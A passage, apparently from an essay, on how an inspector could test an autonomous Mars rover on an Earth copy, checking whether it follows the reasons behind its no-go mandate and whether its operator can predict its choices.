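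The inspector could use the copy on Earth to test tracking by running the chain twice with a block that has fallen from the north bank and lies south of the line. In one run, the mandate's stated reason for keeping off the bank is that its material must stay clean. In the other, the reason is that rocks fall from it. The rover should leave the block alone in the first run, but it could reasonably drill in the second if the block is stable and out of danger. If the rover does the same thing in both runs, the team's reason makes no difference to what it does.

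To test tracing, the inspector could ask the person responsible for the drilling to predict what the rover will do in ten unfamiliar situations, then run those situations on the copy. Someone who gets most of the predictions wrong doesn't understand the rover well enough to take responsibility for it. The accuracy of both tests depends on how closely the copy matches the real rover's current software, stored notes and worn parts.

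The inspector could not establish that the north bank is still clean, because pictures don't show bacteria. At most, the inspector could confirm that the rover stayed away from places where it might have left some. The later mission would make the first direct measurement, years after anyone could have stopped the drill.
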